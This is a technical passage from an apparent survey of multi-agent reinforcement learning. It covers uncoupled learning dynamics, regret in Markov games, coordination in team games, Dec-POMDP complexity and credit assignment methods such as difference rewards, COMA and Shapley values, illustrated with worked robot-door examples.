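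The difficulty is that a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other players' payoffs, as in the keep-or-send game. The proof uses games in which changing the others' payoffs changes player 1's equilibrium probability but not player 1's own payoffs or the others' equilibrium policies. An uncoupled rule receives the same inputs in all of these games, so player 1's policy must stay unchanged at each of those probabilities and therefore has no tendency to return to equilibrium.

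The same holds for each player, so every diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives at equilibrium is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. This rules out convergence at a steady rate from every nearby starting point, which would require all of them to have negative real parts.

Extra memory only partly overcomes the theorem's limits on learning rules. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives all its actions positive probability, some rule with auxiliary variables converges to that equilibrium from nearby. However, every such rule fails in some other game. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) describes another result by Hart and Mas-Colell. A randomised rule that remembers the last two rounds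 can find an equilibrium in every game that has one in deterministic choices, but remembering one round is not enough.

Searching for an approximate equilibrium can also take very long. According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), uncoupled rules can reach one, but in games with $n$ players and two actions each, any such rule may need a number of rounds exponential in $n$.

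### Why regret is harder to control when actions change the state

Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for Nash equilibria does not apply to coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). In a one-state game, if every agent uses a no-regret algorithm, their average joint play converges to the set of CCEs. This guarantee does not carry over to running a no-regret algorithm in every state of a Markov game, because a different policy would have reached different states.

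Suppose that robot 1 waits at an inner door, and that going instead would have gained it one point in every odd episode and lost it one point in every even episode. The gains and losses cancel, so robot 1 has no regret at that door. But suppose also that in even episodes robot 2 blocks any robot that takes the left-hand corridor. A policy of taking that corridor and then going at the inner door would reach the door only in odd episodes, so it would collect the gains without the losses.

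Yorulmaz and colleagues write this as a formula. Their agents minimise costs, so a positive difference is a loss to the agent. The regret of agent $i$ against another policy $\mu$ is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\tau} \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^{\mu}(\tau) \sum_{a} Q_t(s_\tau, a)\,\big[\pi_t(a \mid s_\tau) - \mu(a \mid \tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a history up to step $h$, $s_\tau$ is the state in which it ends, and $d_t^\mu(\tau)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would have produced that history in episode $t$. With one state and one step, every weight is 1. In a Markov game the weights depend on $\mu$, on the transitions and on the other agents' changing policies, and the learner knows none of them.

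Foster and colleagues prove that this difficulty extends beyond known algorithms. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm produces a sequence of independent policies with low regret for every agent in every Markov game. This holds even when all agents run the same algorithm, so it does not depend on hostile opponents. It holds for two agents whose policies depend only on the state and step. With three agents, it holds for policies with any memory, under a slightly stronger assumption. It also holds if a central computer knows the whole game and chooses all the policies, as long as the agents randomise independently.

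The proof turns a sequence of $T$ independent joint policies with low regret for every agent into a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. The average of the sequence is a CCE that mixes the $T$ policies. In a long episode, an agent that watches its opponent's moves can learn which of these policies the opponent is following and respond to it. Because the average is a CCE, the agent cannot gain much by doing this, so play must already be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, which is hard to find. The argument does not apply to the CCE computed by backward induction, because there the agents share fresh randomness at every step. V-learning runs in polynomial time, so the policies its agents play during learning cannot have low regret in general unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

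Foster and colleagues show, without any complexity assumption, that if the game is unknown, any algorithm may need a number of episodes that is exponential in the number of agents.

### A layered algorithm and its price

These results do not rule out slow algorithms. Yorulmaz and colleagues published one in September 2026 that uses neither shared randomness nor communication. It works in every general-sum game of $H$ steps if each agent learns, after every episode, the exact expected cost of each of its actions in every state.

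The algorithm is a layered version of optimistic mirror descent, a relative of gradient ascent suited to probabilities. Before an episode, an agent adjusts its policy in each state as if the last episode's action values were about to recur. Afterwards it repeats the adjustment with the values that did occur. The learning rate for step $h$ of the game is

$$\eta_h = \eta_0\, T^{-\alpha_h}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1},$$

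so early steps learn slowly and late steps learn fast. The chance of reaching a late state depends on the policies at earlier steps. If these change slowly, the unknown weights in the regret formula also change slowly, and the agents at the later steps can keep up.

After $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the average play is a CCE with an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. The guarantee covers deviations that use the whole history. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when $H = 1$, 40 times as many when $H = 5$, and 1,300 times as many when $H = 10$.

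Agents that observe only their own trajectories hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes and estimate the action values from those episodes. The error then has the same kind of dependence on $H$, with extra polynomial factors. The proof also requires that every state has at least some fixed probability of occurring whenever all agents explore a little.

With discounting, the algorithm can cut the game off after about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, as backward induction does. For any fixed $\gamma$, the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. For costs between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.1 (1% of the largest possible total), the algorithm plans over 51 steps and the bound still exceeds $10^{51}$ episodes. In four small games, the measured error fell within 1,000 episodes with exact feedback, and over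 500,000 episodes with sampled feedback. These runs show progress on easy cases but do not test the bound.

The lower bound that Yorulmaz and colleagues prove for independent learners assumes the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", the conjecture that End of the Line takes exponential time in the worst case. If the hypothesis holds, then for every fixed rational discount factor and any polynomial limit on the number of policies in the mixture, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below some threshold that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Like the result of Foster and colleagues, this bound also applies to central computation. It does not apply to a fixed error such as 1%, for which their algorithm with exact feedback needs only polynomially many episodes when $\gamma$ is also fixed. The exact complexity of reaching high accuracy remains open.

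### What ordinary learners reach

When agents learn continuously along one trajectory, regret against a whole policy also cannot be calculated from the recorded history. If robot 1 had followed another policy, robot 2 would have gathered different data and learned something else, so the history does not determine what robot 1 would have earned.

In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) measure an agent's regret against changing only its current action, while the other agents use their current policies in that state and everyone follows the current joint policy afterwards. An agent can make this comparison if it has low regret in each state and estimates the value of the current joint policy accurately. Common actor-critic and policy-gradient methods do both. For an episodic policy-gradient method, they prove that in every finite discounted game this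 expected regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes.

This convergence is to a weaker kind of equilibrium than a stationary Nash equilibrium. In one example, each of two players can invest 0.5 to raise the chance of moving from a bad state to a good one by a third. Stationary Nash equilibria allow three pairs of investment probabilities in the bad state: one player always invests and the other never does, the reverse, or each invests half the time. The weaker kind allows a whole region of pairs around them, including one in which each player invests a third of the time.

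## Cooperation between agents that share one reward

When all agents share one reward and see the state, there is arguably no game left to solve, because a single controller choosing everyone's actions would face an ordinary MDP over joint actions. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) calls this model a multiagent MDP and asks how far single-agent methods carry over to it.

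### The joint-action MDP

Let $V^*(s)$ be the controller's optimal value from state $s$. Separate agents cannot achieve a higher expected return, even if they use memory, private randomness or a shared signal. However they act, each joint action has some probability given the past. The controller could choose joint actions with the same probabilities and get the same expected return.

Separate agents can also earn the controller's optimal return. Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for the controller, and it assigns one joint action $(a_1^*(s), \dots, a_n^*(s))$ to each state. If each agent $i$ plays $a_i^*(s)$, the team does what the controller would do, and the agents don't need to communicate because they all see $s$. Shared randomness, which let the robots at the door split their rewards fairly, cannot raise the team's return any further. The optimal joint policy is also a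 Nash equilibrium, since a deviation that helped one agent would help the whole team.

Agents that share one reward can also learn with a single-agent method. If they see one another's actions, each can run Q-learning on a table of joint actions. Melo and Ribeiro point out that agents receiving the same rewards then hold the same table at every step, and that it converges to the optimal values however they choose their actions, provided they keep trying every joint action in every state.

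All agents must follow their parts of the same optimal joint policy. If there is only one such policy, each agent can work it out alone.

### Two optimal joint actions at one door

The team version of the door game has two. These are the optimal joint action values at the door, where the optimal value is 3:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | 0.7 | 3 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 3 | 2.7 |

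Each robot has an entry of 3 for going and another for waiting, so the table gives it no reason to prefer either action. If both robots choose with a fair coin at every step, the team gets 1.818 on average.

A joint wait only delays the robots, while a collision also carries a penalty of 2, so each robot should go less than half the time. Identical robots do best if each goes with probability 0.243, which earns 2.286. Memory cannot improve on this, because the robots stay at the door only after a collision or a joint wait, and in both cases they have taken the same action. With a convention about who goes first, they would earn 0.714 more.

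That loss also affects decisions in other states. Suppose the robots are one step away from the door and could instead take a side exit that gives the team a reward of 2.5. The joint controller chooses the door, since $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. Robots without a convention should take the exit, since the door is worth only $0.9 \times 2.286 = 2.06$ to them. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* handles this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the MDP. Value iteration can then assign the door different values depending on whether the robots have already agreed on roles.

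Melo and Ribeiro separate learning the game (estimating the joint action values) from learning to coordinate, for which they use biased adaptive play. Each agent remembers the last $m$ joint actions in a state and draws $K$ of them at random. If the others kept to their parts of one optimal joint action in every drawn play, and at least one drawn play was optimal, the agent repeats its part of the most recent optimal one. Otherwise it responds to the sample as if optimal joint actions gave a reward of 1 and all others 0. With $N$ agents, the team settles on an optimal joint action with probability 1 if $m \ge K(N+2)$, so remembering eight plays is enough for two agents that each draw two.

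### The penalty game

At the door the trouble comes from a tie. Learners can also miss an optimum that has no rival. Garrido-Merchán gives a one-step team game with these shared payoffs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A joint controller picks A for both agents and gets 10. Independent learners see only their own actions and rewards. Early in training a partner tries its three actions about equally often, so an agent's estimates approach the averages of the rows:

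- A: $(10 - 20 + 0)/3 = -3.33$
- B: $(-20 + 6 + 0)/3 = -4.67$
- C: $(0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33$

Both agents therefore turn to C and earn 4. After that, the evidence for C grows stronger, because an agent that tries A while its partner plays C gets 0. Both would have to try A at the same time, and often, to learn its value.

In relative overgeneralisation, each agent rates an action by its average reward over the actions its partner takes, so it can prefer an action that is tolerable with any partner to one that is excellent only with the right partner.

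Non-stationarity does not fully explain the drift. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) reports a result by Peshkin and colleagues that the gradient of a team's return splits exactly into the agents' separate gradients. A central computer that follows this gradient while keeping the agents' choices independent will also drift to C if it starts from equal probabilities. Only a controller that can raise the probability of the pair (A, A) without also raising that of other pairs containing A climbs towards 10.

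### What Claus and Boutilier found

The classic experiments, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), compared independent learners with joint-action learners. A joint-action learner stores a value for every joint action and counts how often its partner has chosen each of the partner's own actions.

In a game that pays 10 if the agents match and 0 if they don't, independent learners and joint-action learners both coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching outcomes in about half of the trials. The joint-action learners were only a little faster. They knew the whole payoff table, but they chose actions by averaging the payoffs over the partner's past behavior, which gives nearly the same values as an independent learner's estimates.

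In the penalty game, each agent has two risky actions and one safe action. Both agents receive 10 if they choose the same risky action, a penalty $k \le 0$ if they choose different risky actions, and 2 if both play safe. All other combinations give 0. With a partner that chooses uniformly at random, a risky action averages $(10+k)/3$ and the safe one $2/3$, so the safe action has the higher average when $k < -8$. In experiments with this game, the chance of reaching an outcome worth 10 depended strongly on the size of the penalty.

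A second game shows that learners can leave a bad outcome and still stop short of the best one.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents begin at (C, C), worth 5. Agent 2 finds that B earns 6 when agent 1 plays C, and switches. Agent 1 then finds that B earns 7 when agent 2 plays B, and switches too. They stay at (B, B) because moving to (A, A) gives a payoff of $-30$ along the way unless both switch at once.

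Claus and Boutilier argue, somewhat informally, that both kinds of learner reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability approaching 1 in such one-state team games. For this to happen, the learning rates must shrink as in Q-learning, and exploration must fade without ever stopping. The equilibrium is not guaranteed to be a good one. The fading exploration also makes each switch along the way slower than the one before, so they doubt that the convergence guarantee is very useful in complicated games.

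### Optimistic and lenient learners

A low reward in a team game may be due only to a partner's mistake, so several learning methods give more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones.

The most extreme is distributed Q-learning, by Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in which an agent raises an estimate whenever it sees something better and never lowers it. Hysteretic Q-learning, by Matignon and colleagues (2007), lowers estimates too, but more slowly. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ when the outcome is better than expected and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it is worse. Against a partner that chooses at random in Garrido-Merchán's penalty game, the estimates settle around these values:

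| Update rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −3.33 | −4.67 | 1.33 |
| Hysteretic, $\beta = 0.1\alpha$ | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Distributed | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Hysteretic learners prefer A whenever $\beta$ is less than $0.3\alpha$. With a larger $\beta$ they go back to C.

Distributed Q-learning finds the optimal values if the rewards and transitions involve no chance. It also breaks ties, because each agent stores an action along with its estimates and replaces it only when its best estimate for that state rises. At the door, the first time one robot goes and the other waits, both robots' best estimates rise to 3 and both store the action they just took. A later success with the roles reversed raises neither estimate, so the robots keep their first convention.

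An optimistic learner cannot tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. When the shutter blocks the single robot's door on three steps in four, going earns $-0.25$ on average, but an agent that remembers only the best outcome values going at 2 and keeps choosing it.

Lenient Q-learning reduces the optimism over time. An agent ignores a disappointing outcome with probability $1 - e^{-K\tau}$, where $K$ is a constant and $\tau$ is a temperature. Each state-action pair has its own temperature, which falls as the agent updates that pair's value. With $K = 1$, the agent ignores about 95% of disappointing outcomes at a temperature of 3 and about 10% at a temperature of 0.1. By the time the agent counts most bad outcomes, its partner has usually settled down, so the average reflects the partner's settled behavior. Amato's account suggests that this can outperform the hysteretic version, but it requires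 a table of temperatures as large as the Q-table.

Claus and Boutilier tried optimistic exploration instead, using joint-action learners in their penalty game at $k = -10$. Agents that rated each action by its best possible outcome did badly, because both risky actions looked worth 10 to them and two agents that pick between these at random average 0. Agents that weighted the best outcome by the probability that their partner would supply it ended up with a reward of 10 every time. So did agents that gave equal weight to the best outcome and the ordinary average, and these also earned more along the way. This was one small game, and Claus and Boutilier called the experiments preliminary.

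*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the same idea from these methods to optimistic versions of PPO, and criticizes most optimistic methods for relying on ad hoc adjustments. It connects optimism to the theory of risk-seeking agents, which fits the shutter example. Garrido-Merchán thinks that these methods select an equilibrium and that the averages in the penalty game justify them, since no convergence theorem does.

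Exploration remains a problem with much larger models. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to work together, using models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They found that adding independent noise to each arm's movements, the usual way to explore, disrupted precise coordination. They instead froze the model and varied only its internal random input, so each arm explored among movements the model was already likely to produce. The full method raised the average success rate in real-world tasks by 44%, but this gain also reflects better data and a separate training stage on recorded attempts.

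### When each agent sees only part of the state

So far every agent has seen the state. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, drops that assumption. It has the parts of a team game, with a single reward function $R(s,a)$, and two more:

- a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent $i$;
- an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability that the agents receive the observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ when joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

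In a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), each agent bases its actions on its own history of actions and observations, and cannot see the other agents' observations. If the agents' combined observations always determine the state, the model is a decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP). A Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so a shared random signal cannot raise the team's best return.

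In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, which lasts one step, two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, $-10$ if both enter the other one, and $p$ if they enter different doors.

A controller that saw both signals would send both rescuers through the same door and earn 6 on average. If each rescuer follows its own signal, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up otherwise, so they earn $6 + 0.32p$ on average. With $p = -2$ that is 5.36, the best they can do. With $p = -20$ it is $-0.4$, and they do better by ignoring their signals and always entering the left door, which earns 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so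 whether the rescuers should use them depends on $p$, the reward for splitting up.

A single agent that cannot see the state can use a standard method, which is to replace the state with a belief, the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed, and then solve an MDP whose states are beliefs. This method fails in the example because the score depends on the partner's door as well as the victim, and the partner chooses a door using a signal the rescuer never saw. A rescuer's belief about the victim is therefore not enough.

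A planner that works out every agent's behavior in advance can still reduce the problem to an MDP. Garrido-Merchán credits this theorem to Dibangoye and colleagues (2016). The state of the new MDP is a probability distribution over the true state and all the agents' histories together. An action gives each agent a rule for what to do after every history it might have. The reduction is exact, but the number of possible actions can be enormous. The two rescuers have 4 possible rules each, which makes 16 pairs. If three agents each have eight possible private observations and four actions, each agent has 65,536 possible rules, which makes about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations for a single step.

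### NEXP-completeness

The number of joint policies grows even faster with the length of the game. With two observations and two actions, an agent that acts for three steps has to plan for 7 possible histories, so it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. With five steps they have about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, and with ten steps $2^{2046}$.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method avoids this growth in general. Deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount is NEXP-complete for two or more agents if the horizon is shorter than the number of states, and the same holds for Dec-MDPs. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution here is a joint policy, which may itself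 be exponentially long. The same question can be solved in polynomial time for an MDP, and in polynomial memory for a single agent that cannot see the state.

This result is stronger than the PPAD-hardness of finding equilibria, which rules out fast algorithms only if an unproved conjecture holds. P and NEXP provably differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. Most complexity theorists also believe that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

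Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman published a simpler proof for Dec-POMDPs in an earlier conference paper of the same title. It starts from a tiling problem that is NEXP-complete: given some types of tile and rules for which may be neighbours, can anyone tile a floor of $n \times n$ squares, where $n$ is written in binary? The proof turns the floor into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses 1 in any of these cases:

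- the squares are the same and the tiles differ;
- the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit;
- the first square is the corner and its tile is not the required one.

The agents can guarantee no loss only if a valid tiling of the whole floor exists. Neither agent knows the other's square, so their policies must agree in advance on a tile for every square. A floor about a million squares wide has about a trillion squares, although revealing the two positions takes only 80 steps. A controller that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit each other.

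Many practical problems are easier than this. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of problems with complexity between P and NEXP, such as those in which no agent's actions affect another agent's transitions or observations. They give polynomial-time algorithms for some problems in this last class where the agents work towards a goal. They also find that communication can improve the team's performance but does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they study.

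### Centralised training with decentralised execution

If agents could share all their observations at every step, instantly and without any loss of reward, a joint controller would again face a single-agent problem, though one with a hidden state. In many systems they can't. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots pushing a box, where communicating takes time away from pushing. *ACPO* (2026) gives power grids as an example of a system unsuited to central control.

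Some centralised methods avoid scoring every joint action but still need agents to communicate. The Multi-Agent Transformer picks one agent's action at a time, so for ten robots with five actions each, it scores 50 options instead of 9.8 million. But each choice depends on the whole team's observations and on the choices already made. Amato therefore classifies the method as centralised execution, although other researchers often describe it differently.

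Training, however, often takes place in a simulator, where a computer can record the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this information to learn policies $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ that depend only on agent $i$'s own history $h_i$. A common design trains a critic, a network that estimates a value such as $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agents no longer use the critic once they are deployed. Some methods use the extra information to divide the shared reward among the agents, and others use it to build the team's value from a separate value for each agent.

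*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts methods into three categories by the information available during training and during execution. The table applies the paper's categories to the rescuers.

| | Training uses | Each agent acts on | Best score, $p=-2$ | Best score, $p=-20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | everyone's information | everyone's information | 6 | 6 |
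| Centralised training, decentralised execution | everyone's information | its own | 5.36 | 0 |
| Decentralised training and execution | each agent's own | its own | 5.36 | 0 |

Central training can help agents find the best decentralised policy, but it can't make that policy any better. A controller trained on both signals can't be split between the rescuers, because each rescuer's half of the policy depends on both signals. Splitting the policy works only when every agent sees the same thing, as in the joint-action MDP.

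Central training can also settle which robot goes first at the door, but the convention holds only among agents that trained together. Suppose robot 1 always goes first in one training run and robot 2 always goes first in another. Both runs reach the optimal return of 3, but pairing robots from different runs again leads to endless collisions or endless waiting. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs.

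## Credit assignment over time and across agents

A reward can arrive long after the action that led to it, so a single agent must work out which of its earlier actions were worth repeating. When a team shares one reward, the agents must also work out whose actions were worth repeating, even if they train together.

### Which action earned the reward

Suppose the single robot from the shutter example starts at a junction. Turning left leads through a corridor to the door, which has a value of 1.613 under the robot's policy of always going. Turning right leads to a dead end with a value of 0. Neither turn earns a reward by itself. If the robot turns left and later collects a reward of 2 at the door, the credit belongs partly to the turn and partly to luck with the shutter.

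The temporal-difference (TD) error separates the two:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The TD error measures how much a step improves the robot's prospects. If the robot turns left half the time, the junction has a value of $0.5 \times 0.81 \times 1.613 = 0.653$, and the TD errors are as follows.

| Step | Reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | 0.653 |
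| Turn right at the junction | 0 | −0.653 |
| Walk along the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Go at the door, doorway clear | 2 | 0.387 |
| Go at the door, shutter down | −1 | −1.161 |

The left turn receives credit immediately, two steps before any reward. The walk receives none, because the robot had no choice there. The credit due to chance at the door averages to zero, since $0.75 \times 0.387 = 0.25 \times 1.161$. Over a whole episode, the discounted TD errors add up to the return minus the value of the starting state.

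All this assumes that $V$ is accurate. If $V$ starts at 0 everywhere, the first reward changes only the door's value. The corridor's value changes on the next visit, and the junction's on the one after. An agent can speed this up by adding several observed rewards before using $V$ to estimate the rest, but its estimate then also includes the randomness of all those steps. TD($\lambda$) averages the estimates for every number of steps $n$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$.

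### Which agent earned it

Suppose 101 agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and every agent receives the sum of all the choices as its reward. Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises an agent's reward by 1. The other 100 choices, which the agent does not control, have a total variance of $100 \times \tfrac14 = 25$, so they add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to that reward.

After $n$ samples of each action, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference of 1 equals two standard errors when $n = 200$. With $N$ agents, the same calculation gives $n = 2(N-1)$, so a team of five needs only 8 samples of each action. All the noise comes from teammates, since nothing in this environment is random.

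Using the TD error doesn't reduce the noise, because subtracting the expected reward, 50.5, from every sample shifts both averages equally. Waiting for the other agents' policies to settle doesn't help either. If every agent comes to choose 1 with probability 0.95, the noise falls, but each agent then tries 0 only once in twenty rounds on average. These two effects cancel exactly, so the team needs $4(N-1) = 400$ rounds whatever probability the agents share.

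### Difference rewards

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert give two criteria for the reward that a designer assigns to each agent. The reward should be "factored", meaning that a change in the agent's action raises its own reward exactly when it raises the team's. It should also have high "learnability", which is roughly the effect of the agent's choice on its reward divided by the noise. A shared reward is always factored, but its learnability is $1/5$ in the example and falls as the team grows.

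A difference reward meets the first requirement and usually does much better on the second. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$:

$$D_i(s, a) = R(s, a) - R(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)).$$

The subtracted term doesn't contain $a_i$, so when the others' choices are fixed, switching actions changes $D_i$ by exactly as much as it changes $R$, and both rewards rank the agent's actions in the same order. In the example with 101 agents and a default of 0, $D_i$ is simply the agent's own choice, so the others' choices add no noise and one sample of each action is enough. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this reward the "wonderful life utility", because it measures what would change if the agent "had never existed".

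The choice of default matters more than this easy case suggests. The table shows robot 1's immediate reward in the team version of the door game under three schemes. The last column gives the variance of that reward when robot 2 picks its action by a fair coin toss, averaged over robot 1's two actions.

| Robot 1's reward | Both go | Only robot 1 goes | Only robot 2 goes | Both wait | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
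| Shared reward | −2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Minus the reward if robot 1 had waited | −5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Minus the average over robot 1's two actions | −2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |

Under every scheme, going scores 3 more than waiting if robot 2 waits and 5 less if robot 2 goes. But using waiting as the default action nearly doubles the noise. Subtracting the average over the agent's own actions gives the least noise, and Tumer and Wolpert show that this holds in general under mild approximations. They call this version the "aristocrat utility".

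In their experiment, each of 100 agents decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, and the team tried to bring the average error as close to zero as possible. Over 200 steps, agents that learned from the shared reward improved little, a simple random search did better, and agents with the aristocrat utility did best. In teams of 1,000, agents with the aristocrat utility outperformed the search by a factor of up to twenty. As the team grew, the results of agents with a fixed default action improved no faster than those of agents that chose at random.

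Computing a difference reward requires the reward for a joint action that the agents did not take, which a learner often doesn't know. A simulator can supply it, but this requires one extra simulation per agent per step, and someone must still choose the default action.

In a game with many steps, difference rewards can also mislead an agent, because the subtracted term depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions affect. Suppose robot 1 can lead its partner into room A, where the partner earns 10 without any help, or into room B, where the partner earns nothing and robot 1 can earn 1. Robot 1's difference reward is 0 in room A and 1 in room B, so it picks room B, and the team earns 1 instead of 10. Difference rewards are sure to rank an agent's actions as the team reward does only if the comparison covers the whole future return instead of the immediate reward.

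### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, make that longer comparison with a learned value function. Their method, COMA, trains one critic for the team, $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which the agents use only during training. Agent $i$'s credit is

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')).$$

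The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which holds the others' actions fixed and averages over the actions agent $i$ might have taken under its current policy, given its history $h_i$. It has the form of the aristocrat utility, so it needs neither a default action nor extra simulations.

Take the team version of the door again, with two robots that toss fair coins on every step. Their value is 1.818.

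| Joint action | $Q$ | Shared credit, $Q - V$ | COMA, robot 1 | COMA, robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | −0.364 | −2.182 | −1.682 | −1.682 |
| Only robot 1 goes | 3 | 1.182 | 0.682 | 1.682 |
| Only robot 2 goes | 3 | 1.182 | 1.682 | 0.682 |
| Both wait | 1.636 | −0.182 | −0.682 | −0.682 |

When only robot 1 goes, the shared signal gives both robots equal credit. COMA gives robot 2 more credit for waiting than it gives robot 1 for going, because the robots would have collided if robot 2 had also gone, but would only have lost a step if robot 1 had waited.

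The baseline does not change what the agents learn on average. A policy-gradient method multiplies each credit by the gradient of $\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. For any amount $b$ that doesn't depend on $a_i$,

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The expected update is therefore the same as with the shared credit and differs only in noise, so COMA cannot fix relative overgeneralisation. In the penalty game, its agents still drift towards the safe action C, but more steadily. Garrido-Merchán pairs the baseline with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory, which leaves each bidder with the total benefit to everyone minus an amount that its own bid cannot influence.

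Foerster and colleagues also had to keep the critic small. Their critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of a single agent's actions. For ten robots with five actions each, this means 5 outputs instead of the 9.8 million needed to cover every joint action. On small battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA beat other actor-critic methods on average, and its best agents came close to controllers that had access to the whole state.

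The credit is accurate only if the critic correctly estimates the value of actions the agent did not take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) stresses that the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately only if the agent has tried each action often enough in that state. If a robot has almost stopped going at the door, there is little data on what would happen if it went.

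### Credits that add up

In the second row of the COMA table, the two robots' credits total 2.364, twice the team's advantage of 1.182. Comparisons that change one agent at a time can count a joint success more than once, or not at all. If lifting a box worth 10 takes two robots, removing either one loses 10, so each gets a credit of 10. If two search agents find the same answer, worth 10, removing either one loses nothing, so neither gets credit.

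The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in the same year as the Markov game, divides the total exactly. Let $v(C)$ be what a group $C$ of the $n$ agents achieves without the rest. Agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \Big( v(C_\sigma \text{ with } i) - v(C_\sigma) \Big),$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all $n!$ orders in which the agents can join, and $C_\sigma$ is the group already present when agent $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is therefore the average amount it adds to the group's value when the agents join one by one in a random order. Each lifter and each searcher gets 5. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every possible group, which is 1,024 values for ten agents and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for 101.

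A fair division can still give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose that a collision at the door only slows the robots down, so the team earns 1 instead of 3, and that an absent robot counts as one that waits. If robot 2 goes, robot 1's Shapley value for going as well is $\tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12(1-3) = 0.5$, and its value for waiting is 0. Robot 1 would therefore go, reducing the team's reward by 2. Its difference reward for going would be −2, which correctly ranks going below waiting.

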